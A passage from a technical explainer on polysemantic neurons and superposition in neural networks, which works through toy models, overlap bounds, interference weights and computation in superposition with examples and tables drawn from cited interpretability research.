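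So the optimiser can make some axes special even where the architecture and the loss don't depend on the choice of axes. This doesn't make the coordinates readable, because we can tell from an outlier that a coordinate is unusual but not what it represents. Caples and Neuhaus mention only early evidence that features line up with the outlier coordinates.

### When a mixed neuron lowers the loss

Even on privileged axes, a polysemantic neuron can give better predictions than a monosemantic one. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Each input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token.

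If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the right token with certainty in that case. When the neuron is off, the best it can do is to give B, C and D a probability of 1/3 each. The average loss is

(1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for either A or B, the model always has two tokens left to choose between. It gives each a probability of 1/2, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron achieves a lower loss because it splits the possibilities evenly. Pairing A with C or D would work just as well, so the features that share the neuron don't need to have anything in common.

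The advantage grows with the number of features. With 1,000 equally common features, a neuron that is on for only one of them is almost always off, so it lowers the loss by about 0.008, whereas a neuron that is on for 500 of them lowers the loss by 0.69.

The four-feature model has fewer neurons than features, but it shows that neurons can mix features without superposition, since a single on-off neuron has no overlapping directions. With four neurons, the model could give each feature its own neuron and reduce the loss to zero, but two mixed neurons would be enough. If one is on for A and B and the other for A and C, the four on-off patterns identify the four features. When there are enough neurons, giving each feature its own no longer increases the loss compared with mixing them, but it doesn't reduce it either.

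An early plan for building readable models failed because of this problem. *Toy Models of Superposition* had suggested preventing superposition by making activations sparse during training, so that few neurons are active at once. Bricken and colleagues tried this several times, in the most extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still mixed features. If only one of 512 neurons can be active, the layer can distinguish just 512 cases. Text has far more than 512 kinds of context, so each neuron has to cover several.

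The researchers had expected sparse models to predict less well, but thought a readable model would still be valuable for research. They gave up because the neurons were not readable. They think no change of architecture can make a language model fully monosemantic as long as it trains on cross-entropy, the usual loss. Later architectures have still aimed for partial improvements.

Squared error can behave differently. Suppose the same one-neuron model outputs a number for each of the four tokens, and the loss adds up the squared differences from 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. If the neuron is on only for A, the loss is 0 a quarter of the time and 2/3 otherwise, or 0.5 on average. If it is on for A and B, the loss is always 0.5, so the two arrangements tie. A small change in frequencies breaks the tie:

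| Frequency of A | Neuron is on for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (all four equal) | A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 25% (all four equal) | A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 30% (the others equal) | A only | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 30% (the others equal) | A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

When A is slightly more common than the others, the monosemantic neuron is better under squared error, but the mixed one is still better under cross-entropy. If A made up half of all inputs, a neuron for A alone would split the inputs evenly and be the best choice under both losses, but few features of text are nearly that common.

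Bricken and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, the small networks they train to break activations down into features, use squared error. Sparsity may therefore help to separate features in these autoencoders, even though it failed to do so in the language model.

### Features that share a neuron by chance

Two features can also end up on the same neuron by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity. At the start of training the weights are random, so some neuron happens to respond to a given feature slightly more than the others do. Training then strengthens that response. If the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both while other neurons represent nothing.

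Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works this out for a small network that has to reproduce its input:

output = ReLU(W Wᵀ x)

The input x has n features, and each training example contains exactly one of them. The hidden layer has m ≥ n neurons, so every feature could have its own. Row i of W shows how strongly feature i activates each hidden neuron. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the activations.

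That penalty leads to a winner-take-all contest. The squared error pushes each weight in a row up in proportion to its current size, while the penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with equal strength. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink. Leaving out a constant factor, the dividing line is

threshold = λ / (1 − S)

where S is the sum of the squared weights in the row. With λ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.05 when S is 0.8 and 0.1 when S is 0.9. It keeps rising as the network learns to represent the feature, until only one neuron is left.

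When two features have the same winning neuron, the result depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs match, each feature also produces a false output for the other, and the resulting error drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, dogs might give a positive activation and aeroplanes a negative one. The false output is then negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero, which leaves no error to separate the two features during training.

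With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of starting with the same leading neuron and a 1/2 chance of having opposite signs, so we should expect about n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that means 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The researchers trained networks across this range, and the results followed the formula closely, with some neurons shared even when there were sixteen per feature. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons.

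It is unclear how far this applies to real models. Activations in the toy network's hidden layer can be negative because the layer has no ReLU. An MLP layer with ReLU cannot tell two features apart by sign. The report suggests that context could distinguish them instead, if the two features never occur in the same kind of text.

The training examples also matter. A reader of the report predicted that sharing would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features often occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. The prediction seems plausible, since opposite activations would cancel when both features were present and the network would miss both.

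Developers don't often penalise activations in this way during training. In the toy network, the penalty makes the neuron axes special. Without it, the features could point in any direction, as in the rotation example. Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. A network that spreads each feature over several neurons loses less when one of them is off, but each neuron then carries parts of several features.

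If sharing is an accident, it may be reversible. The preliminary report suggests an untested method, which is to copy a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and train a little longer. Each copy might then take over one of the features.

### How much does each cause contribute?

Researchers have not measured how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from rotation, the loss, chance or a shortage of neurons. The preliminary report asks whether most of it is necessary or incidental, and whether one could tell from the finished network alone. Shi and colleagues note that a neuron's mixed responses don't show what caused them.

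In principle, we can tell some of these causes apart. If a layer has only rotated its features, some rotation will make every neuron monosemantic, but no rotation can do so if the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. This test requires knowing the features, which we can only estimate in a trained network. Comparing networks trained from different random weights doesn't settle the matter either. Few neurons recur across GPT-2 models, but we would expect this both if chance decides which features share a neuron and if each model settles on different axes.

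Even the amount of polysemanticity is uncertain. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) used words with more than one meaning to examine neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated such a neuron, the two inputs shared a word form and did not involve truly different concepts. A neuron that is active on both river banks and savings banks may be responding only to the word "bank".

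## How networks store more features than they have neurons

A shortage of neurons is probably also a common cause of polysemanticity, because text and images have far more properties worth detecting than a layer has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent the extra features by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. An active feature then makes other features look slightly active too, and the rest of the network has to filter out this interference or work despite it.

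The hypothesis depends on features being sparse. Most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King, and most parts of a photograph don't show a dog's head. Two features with overlapping directions are therefore rarely active together, so their interference does little harm on average. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes such a network as a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron.

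A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. But if we allow small deviations from a right angle, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. This makes it plausible that a network can store more features than it has neurons.

### Signal and interference

Suppose a layer with m dimensions stores d features, where m is smaller than d. Let f be the list of feature values, most of which are zero. In the simplest model, the layer's activations are

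h = W f = f1 w1 + f2 w2 + ... + fd wd

where the columns w1, w2 and so on are the feature directions. We can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with its direction. If all the directions have length 1, the result is

wi · h = fi + the sum of (wi · wj) fj over all other features j

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference. For example, if w1 is (1, 0) and w2 is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6. If only the second feature is active, with a value of 1, then h is (0.6, 0.8). The readout for the first feature is 0.6, although that feature is absent.

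The toy model tries to reproduce f from h with the formula

ReLU(Wᵀ W f + b)

Multiplying by Wᵀ computes all the dot products at once, and the biases b and the ReLU can remove some of the interference. The researchers generated the feature values artificially, so they knew exactly what the layer had to store. Each value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance, which represents how useful the feature is.

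Features with overlapping directions are in superposition only if they can still be recovered. In the definition Shi and colleagues use, a single decoder (a procedure for estimating the features f from the activations h) must recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. Whether a layer meets this definition can depend on which decoders we allow.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and a single dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network can store the first feature and always output 0 for the second. The squared error is then 1 when the second feature is present and 0 otherwise, so it averages p.

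The network can instead store the two features in opposite directions, so that h = f1 − f2, and read them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Features present | h | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) |
| First only | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Second only | −1 | (0, 1) |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) |

The readout is wrong only when both features are present, which has probability p². Both values are then off by 1, so the average squared error is 2p². At p = 0.05, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.005. Dropping a feature gives an error of 0.05, or 0.0475 if the model outputs the dropped feature's average, 0.05, instead of 0.

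A linear readout does much worse on the same activations. At p = 0.05, the best linear estimate of the first feature is 0.05 + h/2. When h is −1, 0 and 1, this gives −0.45, 0.05 and 0.55, but the correct values are 0, 0 (almost always) and 1. The linear readout explains exactly half of the feature's variance however rare the features are, whereas the ReLU readout explains about 95% at p = 0.05 and approaches 100% as p falls. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, which is a linear readout trained to detect one named property. As Shi and colleagues point out, a low probe score doesn't show that the feature is absent.

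### Three features in a plane

Three directions can fit in two dimensions at 120 degrees to each other, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with positive value t, the three dot products with h are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the output is t, 0 and 0, which matches the original feature values.

If two features are active with value 1, their readouts are both 0.5 and the third feature's is −1. After ReLU, the output has the right two features active, but at half their values. If all three are active with value 1, their directions add up to zero, so h is the same as when no feature is active and no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

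*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same arrangement with colours. Red, green and blue each have one of the three directions, and a colour is a weighted sum of them. Dark red (1/3 red) has the same activations as salmon (full red, 2/3 green and 2/3 blue), because equal amounts of all three cancel. If every colour contains at most two of the three, each one has its own point in the plane. This restriction to sparse inputs makes the features recoverable, but the layer can no longer represent salmon or white.

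### The least possible overlap

Once there are more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products of all pairs, counting each pair in both orders, add up to at least

d(d − m)/m

This follows from the matrix WᵀW, which contains all the dot products. Its d diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain directions) add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is smallest when m of them equal d/m, which gives m × (d/m)², or d²/m. The squares of all the entries in the matrix have the same sum as the squares of the eigenvalues. The diagonal contributes d, so the squares of the other entries add up to at least d²/m − d, or d(d − m)/m.

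For three directions in a plane, the bound is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. When the directions are 120 degrees apart, each of the six ordered pairs has a squared dot product of 1/4. These add up to 1.5, so no other arrangement has a smaller total.

In a layer with 512 dimensions, the bound gives a typical overlap of at least 0.043 for 10,000 features and 0.044 for a million, so storing 100 times as many features barely raises the minimum. Interference depends much more on how many features are active at once. If interference from different features has random signs, 20 active features with value 1 produce a typical error of about 0.2. With 500 active features, the error is about 1, as large as the signal.

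The bound applies to the overlap between feature directions, so it doesn't directly limit the error of a nonlinear decoder. For example, three directions in a plane must overlap, but the ReLU readout makes no error when only one feature is active.

### The shapes that training finds

Storing another feature in the toy model lowers the loss because the model can reproduce that feature, but it also raises the loss through interference with the other features. Without ReLU, interference raises the loss at least as much as reproducing the extra feature lowers it. Storing more than m features therefore never lowers the loss overall, and the model keeps only the m most important ones. With ReLU, negative interference doesn't raise the loss when only one feature is active, so the model can store more than m features.

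*Toy Models of Superposition* shows how a model can store more features when each is active less often. In its example, the model had two dimensions for five features of different importance. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

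The report measures how much of a dimension each feature gets by comparing the length of its direction with its total overlap with all directions, including itself. In larger models, these fractions clustered around a few values, which correspond to regular shapes:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Dot products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
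| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

A model with many dimensions combines several such shapes at right angles to each other. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and a pair pointing in opposite directions. Features in different shapes don't interfere with each other, which reduces the risk that many small errors add up.

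The pentagon is the only shape in the table with positive overlaps. When one of its features is active with value 1, both neighbours get a false readout of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes these false readouts, and longer feature directions can compensate for the loss of signal. But the bias also hides any feature whose value is below 0.31.

The researchers suspected that these shapes were "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to their model. Shi and colleagues describe a related model, with a different loss, whose features share one large block of dimensions instead of forming small shapes.

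### Which features share a dimension

Sparsity and importance determine whether a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or is dropped. If the second feature in the one-dimensional example has an importance of I, while the first keeps an importance of 1, dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip, dropping the first gives a loss of p, and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p².

| Probability p | Importance of second feature | Drop second | Drop first | Share | Cheapest |
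|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.003 | Share |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | Share |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.028 | Share |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.044 | Drop second |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Share |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.44 | Drop first |

When two features are rare, sharing one dimension is best whatever their relative importance. When they are more common, sharing is best only if they are about equally important. Otherwise, it is best for the more important feature to have the dimension to itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* found the same three outcomes (sharing, or either feature having the dimension to itself) in trained models with two features and one dimension, and the change between them was abrupt.

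Features that differ in frequency compete in a similar way. When one feature in a pentagon of otherwise identical features became more common, the others moved away from it, which gave it more space. When one became about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model stopped representing the rare feature.

The arrangement of features also depends on which ones occur together. Two features that never occur together can be given opposite directions, because this causes errors only when both are present. The toy model placed features that always occurred together at right angles when there was room, and side by side when there wasn't. When there was too little room even for that, it merged them into one direction. A person looking for "fur" and "ears" in such a model might find only a single direction that represents both.

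Large layers follow similar rules. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 equally common and important features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow layers, the model stored some features well and barely stored the rest, although nothing distinguished the two groups in advance. The second group shrank as the layer widened, and beyond a critical width the model stored every feature.

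This critical width grows roughly as

E log(d/E)

where E is the average number of active features. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the expression is about 265, and the critical width is some constant multiple of that. Below it, interference makes storing every feature more costly than dropping some. A dropped feature costs the same whatever the width, while interference falls as the layer gets wider. When some features are more common than others, the model stores the rare ones last and gives the common ones more room.

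Even in the narrow layers, the model stored more features than it had dimensions. Guo and colleagues show why storing exactly m features can't be optimal when features are sparse and independent. Adding one more feature opposite an existing one removes an error proportional to p and adds one proportional to p², as in the one-dimensional example.

### Why sharing helps the network but not the reader

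The loss is an average over training examples, so an arrangement of features that fails on rare combinations can still have the lowest loss. On a typical input, few features are active and the interference between them is small enough to filter out. It can be too large on unusual inputs, such as adversarial ones designed so that many small overlaps between features add up.

Reading a feature from many neurons also takes the network no more steps than reading it from one. A row of the next weight matrix can compute the dot product of the whole layer with the feature's direction, and the following ReLU can remove weak interference.

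A person who inspects single neurons sees something quite different. Suppose a layer stores five features as a pentagon, with the first feature along the first coordinate. When the features are active one at a time with value 1, the first coordinate takes these values:

| Active feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

A value of 0.31 on the first coordinate could mean that the second or fifth feature is fully active, or that the first is weakly active. The second coordinate would distinguish these cases, but only for someone who already knew the five feature directions. Only the first feature would produce the strongest positive activations on the first coordinate, so that coordinate would look monosemantic.

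The coordinates of this toy layer aren't quite neurons in the sense used so far, because no ReLU acts on them. But in any layer with more features than neurons, each feature can't have its own neuron, however the activations are rotated.

### How wide does the layer have to be?

Mathematicians studied a version of this problem, called compressed sensing, long before it came up in neural networks. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Here the list is f and the measurements are the m activations.

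The required width depends heavily on the decoder. Shi and colleagues compare two results for inputs with at most k active features. If a single linear map has to recover every such input to within a fixed error, the width must grow nearly as k² log d. A sparse-optimisation decoder needs a width of only about k log(d/k). For each input, it searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations, typically by minimising the sum of the absolute feature values. Without the constant factors, which the formulas leave open, the figures for a million features are:

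| Active features (k) | k² log d | k log(d/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,382 | 115 |
| 20 | 5,526 | 216 |

Doubling the number of active features quadruples the first figure and slightly less than doubles the second. Both figures are tiny compared with a million, so even a linear readout can work for far more features than the layer has dimensions, as long as very few are active at once. This is consistent with the 50% limit in the one-dimensional example, where the layer was too narrow for the overlaps to be small.

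Roughly speaking, the sparse decoder works only if no small group of feature directions comes close to cancelling out. Spreading the directions as far apart as possible doesn't guarantee this. The three directions at 120 degrees are perfectly spread, but they add up to zero, so the decoder can't recover an input that activates all three. Suitable random directions meet the condition with high probability, but a trained network's directions may not.

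A network's next layer applies a matrix, adds biases and takes the ReLU, much like the toy model's decoder, rather than searching for a sparse explanation. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many active features such a decoder can handle when all values are 0 or 1 and it only has to identify which features are active. With suitable directions, the limit is about √m active features in the worst case and about m/log d when the active features are random. For m = 4,096 dimensions and d = 1 million features, these limits are 64 and roughly 300, again ignoring constant factors.

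The gap arises because each overlap is about 1/√m. In the worst case, all the interference has the same sign, so √m active features can make the interference as large as the signal. For random features, most of it cancels. Training lowers the average loss, so the random case is probably the better guide to what a network can use, although features in real text are not independent.

All of these results assume the decoder is given the feature directions, or at least has weights suited to them. Training can fit the next layer's weights to the directions, but a person starts with neither the directions nor a list of the features and has to estimate both from activations, for example with a sparse autoencoder. The results also cover only storage, and computing new features with shared neurons can require a wider layer than storage alone.

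### Evidence from language models

The toy models show that superposition can occur in small networks trained on artificial data. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, had already provided evidence of something similar in language. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of "tie", whose vector is approximately a sum of several more basic vectors. Some of these are close to words about clothing, and others are close to words about sports results.

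The most ambitious argument for superposition in large models concerns scaling laws, the regular fall in loss as models grow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy models on features of varying frequency. They weakened superposition with weight decay and strengthened it with the opposite, which pulls feature vectors towards length 1.

With weak superposition, the loss came mainly from features the model had dropped, so how fast it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the model stored every feature and the loss came from interference between them. Since the typical squared overlap between features is about 1/m, where m is the width, doubling the width halved the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequency distributions, except those in which frequency fell very steeply from common to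 rare features.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which converts activations into scores for the next token. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the loss with

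loss = C/m^a + a constant

where the constant covers whatever doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of text. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are close to the predicted 1, though slightly below it.

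The overlaps in the final matrix are limited evidence that the models store abstract features, such as "pet" or "written in French", in superposition. The models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and at most several thousand dimensions, so the token directions have to overlap. The measurement does show that these directions are well spread out, but random directions in m dimensions would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis didn't cover the intermediate layers, where most abstract features would be.

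The exponent has other possible explanations too. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and part of the loss depends on what their layers compute. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how this part changes with depth. They suggest that it falls at a similar rate to the part due to width. If so, the fit can't separate the two. They also mention an earlier theory that predicts the same 1/m decline without superposition, because many parts of a network do the same task and their errors average out. Liu and colleagues think this theory applies mainly to models with more capacity than they need.

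A stronger test would change the interference in a language model and check whether the loss changes as predicted. Guo and colleagues cite a related study that trained narrow "student" models to imitate a language model. For students narrower than a width that scaled as E log(d/E), the loss levelled off at a value that the study attributed to dropped features. To demonstrate superposition directly, researchers would have to recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions and show that the recovery method did not create them.

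A feature also need not be a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. Nobody knows how common such cases are. They make features harder to count, because h = Wf represents each feature with one direction and one value.

If interference limits language models, changes that improve their predictions may also make their neurons harder to read. Liu and colleagues found that toy models with more superposition had lower loss than others of the same width. They therefore propose encouraging superposition in language models so that smaller models could match larger ones.

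## Why the weights cannot be read directly

A weight multiplies one quantity to help compute another, so we can interpret it only if we know what both quantities represent. In the distance network, we could interpret the weight of 1 from the first neuron to the answer because we knew what the neuron computed and that the answer was a distance. If we find a weight of 1 between two neurons in a language model and don't know what either represents, we learn only that the second neuron's input goes up when the first becomes more active.

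Polysemantic neurons make the problem worse. Suppose a neuron responds to four features and is connected, with a weight of 0.5, to a neuron in the next layer that responds to four others. That one weight affects 16 pairs of features, and training can't change it for one pair without changing it for the other 15.

The connection between any two features also involves many weights. Bricken and colleagues found a direction for Arabic script in their one-layer model, in which 27 neurons had coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1. If a feature direction in another layer involved as many neurons, 27 × 27 = 729 weights would contribute substantially to the connection between the two features.

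Someone who knows both feature directions can add up all these contributions. If u is the direction of the earlier feature, v the direction along which the later one is read, and W the matrix between the layers, the total is

v · (W u)

Researchers call this number a virtual weight. For example, suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, −0.6). Then W u is (2.0, 2.2), and the virtual weight v · W u is 1.6 − 1.32 = 0.28. The connection between these two features is weak, even though every entry of W is 1 or 2.

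### Interference weights

Virtual weights can be misleading even when the feature directions are exactly right. Suppose a network only has to copy three features through a layer with two dimensions. Each feature should have a connection of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the other two. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example, the virtual weights are:

| | Copy of first | Copy of second | Copy of third |
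|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second feature | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Third feature | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The six values of −0.5 are interference weights. They exist because the features share dimensions, and they do not help with the task. No other choice of directions could make all six zero, because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

Bricken and colleagues saw what looks like the same effect in a trained language model. They took the Arabic-script direction, which they had found with a sparse autoencoder, and multiplied it by all the matrices between the MLP and the output. This gave each token in the vocabulary a "logit weight", which measures how much the direction raises or lowers that token's score. Most logit weights clustered around zero. A much smaller cluster, with much higher weights, consisted of tokens used to write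 Arabic script.

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the analysis on a second model, trained from different random weights. It had a very similar Arabic-script feature, and the Arabic tokens again had high logit weights. But the weights in the central cluster were largely uncorrelated between the two models. If a small positive weight from "Arabic script" to some English word reflected something about language, we would expect both models to have it. They suggest that these weights would ideally be zero and that superposition prevents this.

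In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 20 dimensions. When they trained two copies of the toy model, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. They call the note preliminary, but their examples show why ignoring small weights isn't enough. In the language model's feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), the apparently useful weights and the interference weights overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them.

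One alternative is to delete each virtual weight and check whether the loss rises. This takes a lot of compute because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Two layers with ten million features each would have 100 trillion possible connections between them.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies this test to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The connections between its tokens, positions, transcoder units and outputs amount to about 331 million virtual weights. Among the weights that connect the token "IN" directly to the output, the largest makes "utions" more likely as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction on that data, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths through the network usually outweigh it, so such a large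 error can persist through training.

Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For a feature of Chinese text, the largest weights came from sensible tokens. But for a feature that is active on line breaks, the weight from the line-break token was hard to find among many weak ones, and the largest positive weights came from positions in the text. Those positions had little effect because a second path through attention cancelled most of their variation.

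Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output increased the loss by only 0.01 nats. That still leaves about 99 million virtual weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that with better units than their transcoder's, fewer virtual weights would be needed.

### Computing with shared neurons

Copying features is the simplest thing a layer can do, but a network also has to combine them. For example, "Michael" followed by "Jordan" suggests basketball, while "Michael" followed by "Phelps" suggests swimming. Each case depends on two features occurring together, which is the logical operation AND. For two features that are either 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute it:

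ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The AND of two features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. A layer with one neuron for each pair of features would be easy to read, but it would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows a way to compute the AND of pairs of features with far fewer neurons if the features are sparse. Each neuron connects to a random selection of the features, with a weight of 1 to each, and has a bias of −1. It therefore outputs the number of its features that are active, minus 1, or 0 if none are. To find the AND of features A and B, we average the outputs of the neurons that connect to both.

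Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with a probability of 10%. About 1% of the neurons, or 100, connect to both A and B. Their average depends on which features are active:

| Active features | Output of the 100 neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | All give 1 | 1 |
| A and C | About 10 also connect to C and give 1 | About 0.1 |
| C and D | About 1 connects to both and gives 1 | About 0.01 |
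| A, B and C | About 10 give 2, the rest give 1 | About 1.1 |

The readout is never too low, and it is too high only when other active features connect to the same neurons. If at most two features are active at once, a cutoff at 0.5 almost certainly gives the right answer for all 499,500 pairs. When many features are active, these shared connections add up and the readout fails.

The weights in this network are simple (all are 0 or 1, and every bias is −1), but a typical neuron connects to 100 unrelated features and helps to compute about 4,950 ANDs. Inspecting the neuron would show that it is active when at least two of those features are present, but not that the layer computes ANDs of particular pairs. Discovering that requires knowing which neurons to average.

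Hänni and colleagues say that a layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions of its features than it has neurons. They prove that, for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required width grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

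Both results describe what happens as the number of features becomes very large, and they may have little bearing on networks of realistic size. Shi and colleagues point out that the first formula contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features. This is less than the 500 billion neurons needed with one neuron per pair of features, but still far more than any real layer has.

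Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights lets a linear readout recover the AND of every pair. So if a probe finds "Michael and Jordan" in a trained layer's activations, this doesn't show that training put it there or that later layers use it.

Errors are another difficulty, because a second layer that computes with slightly wrong inputs produces worse outputs. The proposed solution is to insert extra layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites an experiment in which perturbing activations in large language models gave evidence of error correction for particular features.

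### How many outputs can a layer compute?

It takes far more neurons to compute features than to store them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, compare the two for d′ features. If only a fixed number of features are active at once, about log d′ dimensions are enough to store them. But a network that can be set up to compute any task in a certain family, each with d′ outputs, needs a width of about

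√(d′ log d′)

One such family consists of ordered lists of ANDs. Each task specifies d′ pairs of input features, and the network must output the AND of each pair in the listed order. The same pairs can be listed in d′! different orders. Each order requires different weights, so the weights must hold about log2(d′!) bits, which is roughly d′ log2 d′. A network with a fixed number of m × m matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight can hold only a constant multiple of m² bits. Setting these two bit counts equal gives the formula.

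For a million outputs, log2 d′ is about 20 and √(d′ log2 d′) is about 4,500, again ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also construct a network whose width, about √d′ log d′, is close to the limit. When at most two inputs are active, it computes every AND without error.

The lower bound assumes that the number of layers and the precision of the weights stay fixed as d′ grows, and that one architecture can perform every task in the family. It may make mistakes, but only on fewer than half of a specified set of inputs with two active features. The bound does not establish how many neurons a particular task requires.

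This last point explains how Hänni and colleagues' network can compute the ANDs of all pairs of m features, roughly m²/2 outputs, with a width of only about √m, even though that is below Adler and Shavit's limit. Computing all pairs in the standard order is one fixed task with a short description, so the weights don't have to record which pairs to compute.

Most tasks in Adler and Shavit's family have no such short description. Specifying an arbitrary order for a million outputs takes about 20 bits per output, and a full description of the network's task can't be shorter, even with a perfect list of its features. Real networks may compute something far more regular than a random list of ANDs. But to the extent that they store arbitrary facts, a full explanation has to include those facts, which makes it long.

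### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

These constructions show what weights can do in principle, but not what training produces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) described a trained network that seemed to perform computation in superposition. The network had only 50 neurons but had to output the ReLU of each of its 100 sparse inputs, which were between −1 and 1 when active.

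A network that doesn't share neurons can compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the rest. When an ignored input is active, it is negative half the time, and the correct output is then 0, so ignoring it causes no error. When it is positive, the squared error averages 1/3. The average loss is therefore 1/6 for ignored inputs and 0 for the others, or 0.0833 overall. The trained network had a lower loss than this, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

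Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. Braun and colleagues had embedded the inputs in a larger space along random directions that overlapped slightly, and the network also had a connection that carried the inputs around the neurons. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this was equivalent to training an ordinary one-layer network on the target

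y = ReLU(x) + M x

where M is a matrix that adds a little of every other input to each output. The network could therefore lower its loss by reproducing part of this unintended mixture.

Setting M to zero removed the advantage. A network already trained with the mixture returned to a loss of 0.0833 when training continued without it. Making M larger increased the advantage, up to a point. The evidence is persuasive, although Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs. Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully explain the network, because weights they built by hand from M had a higher loss than the trained ones.

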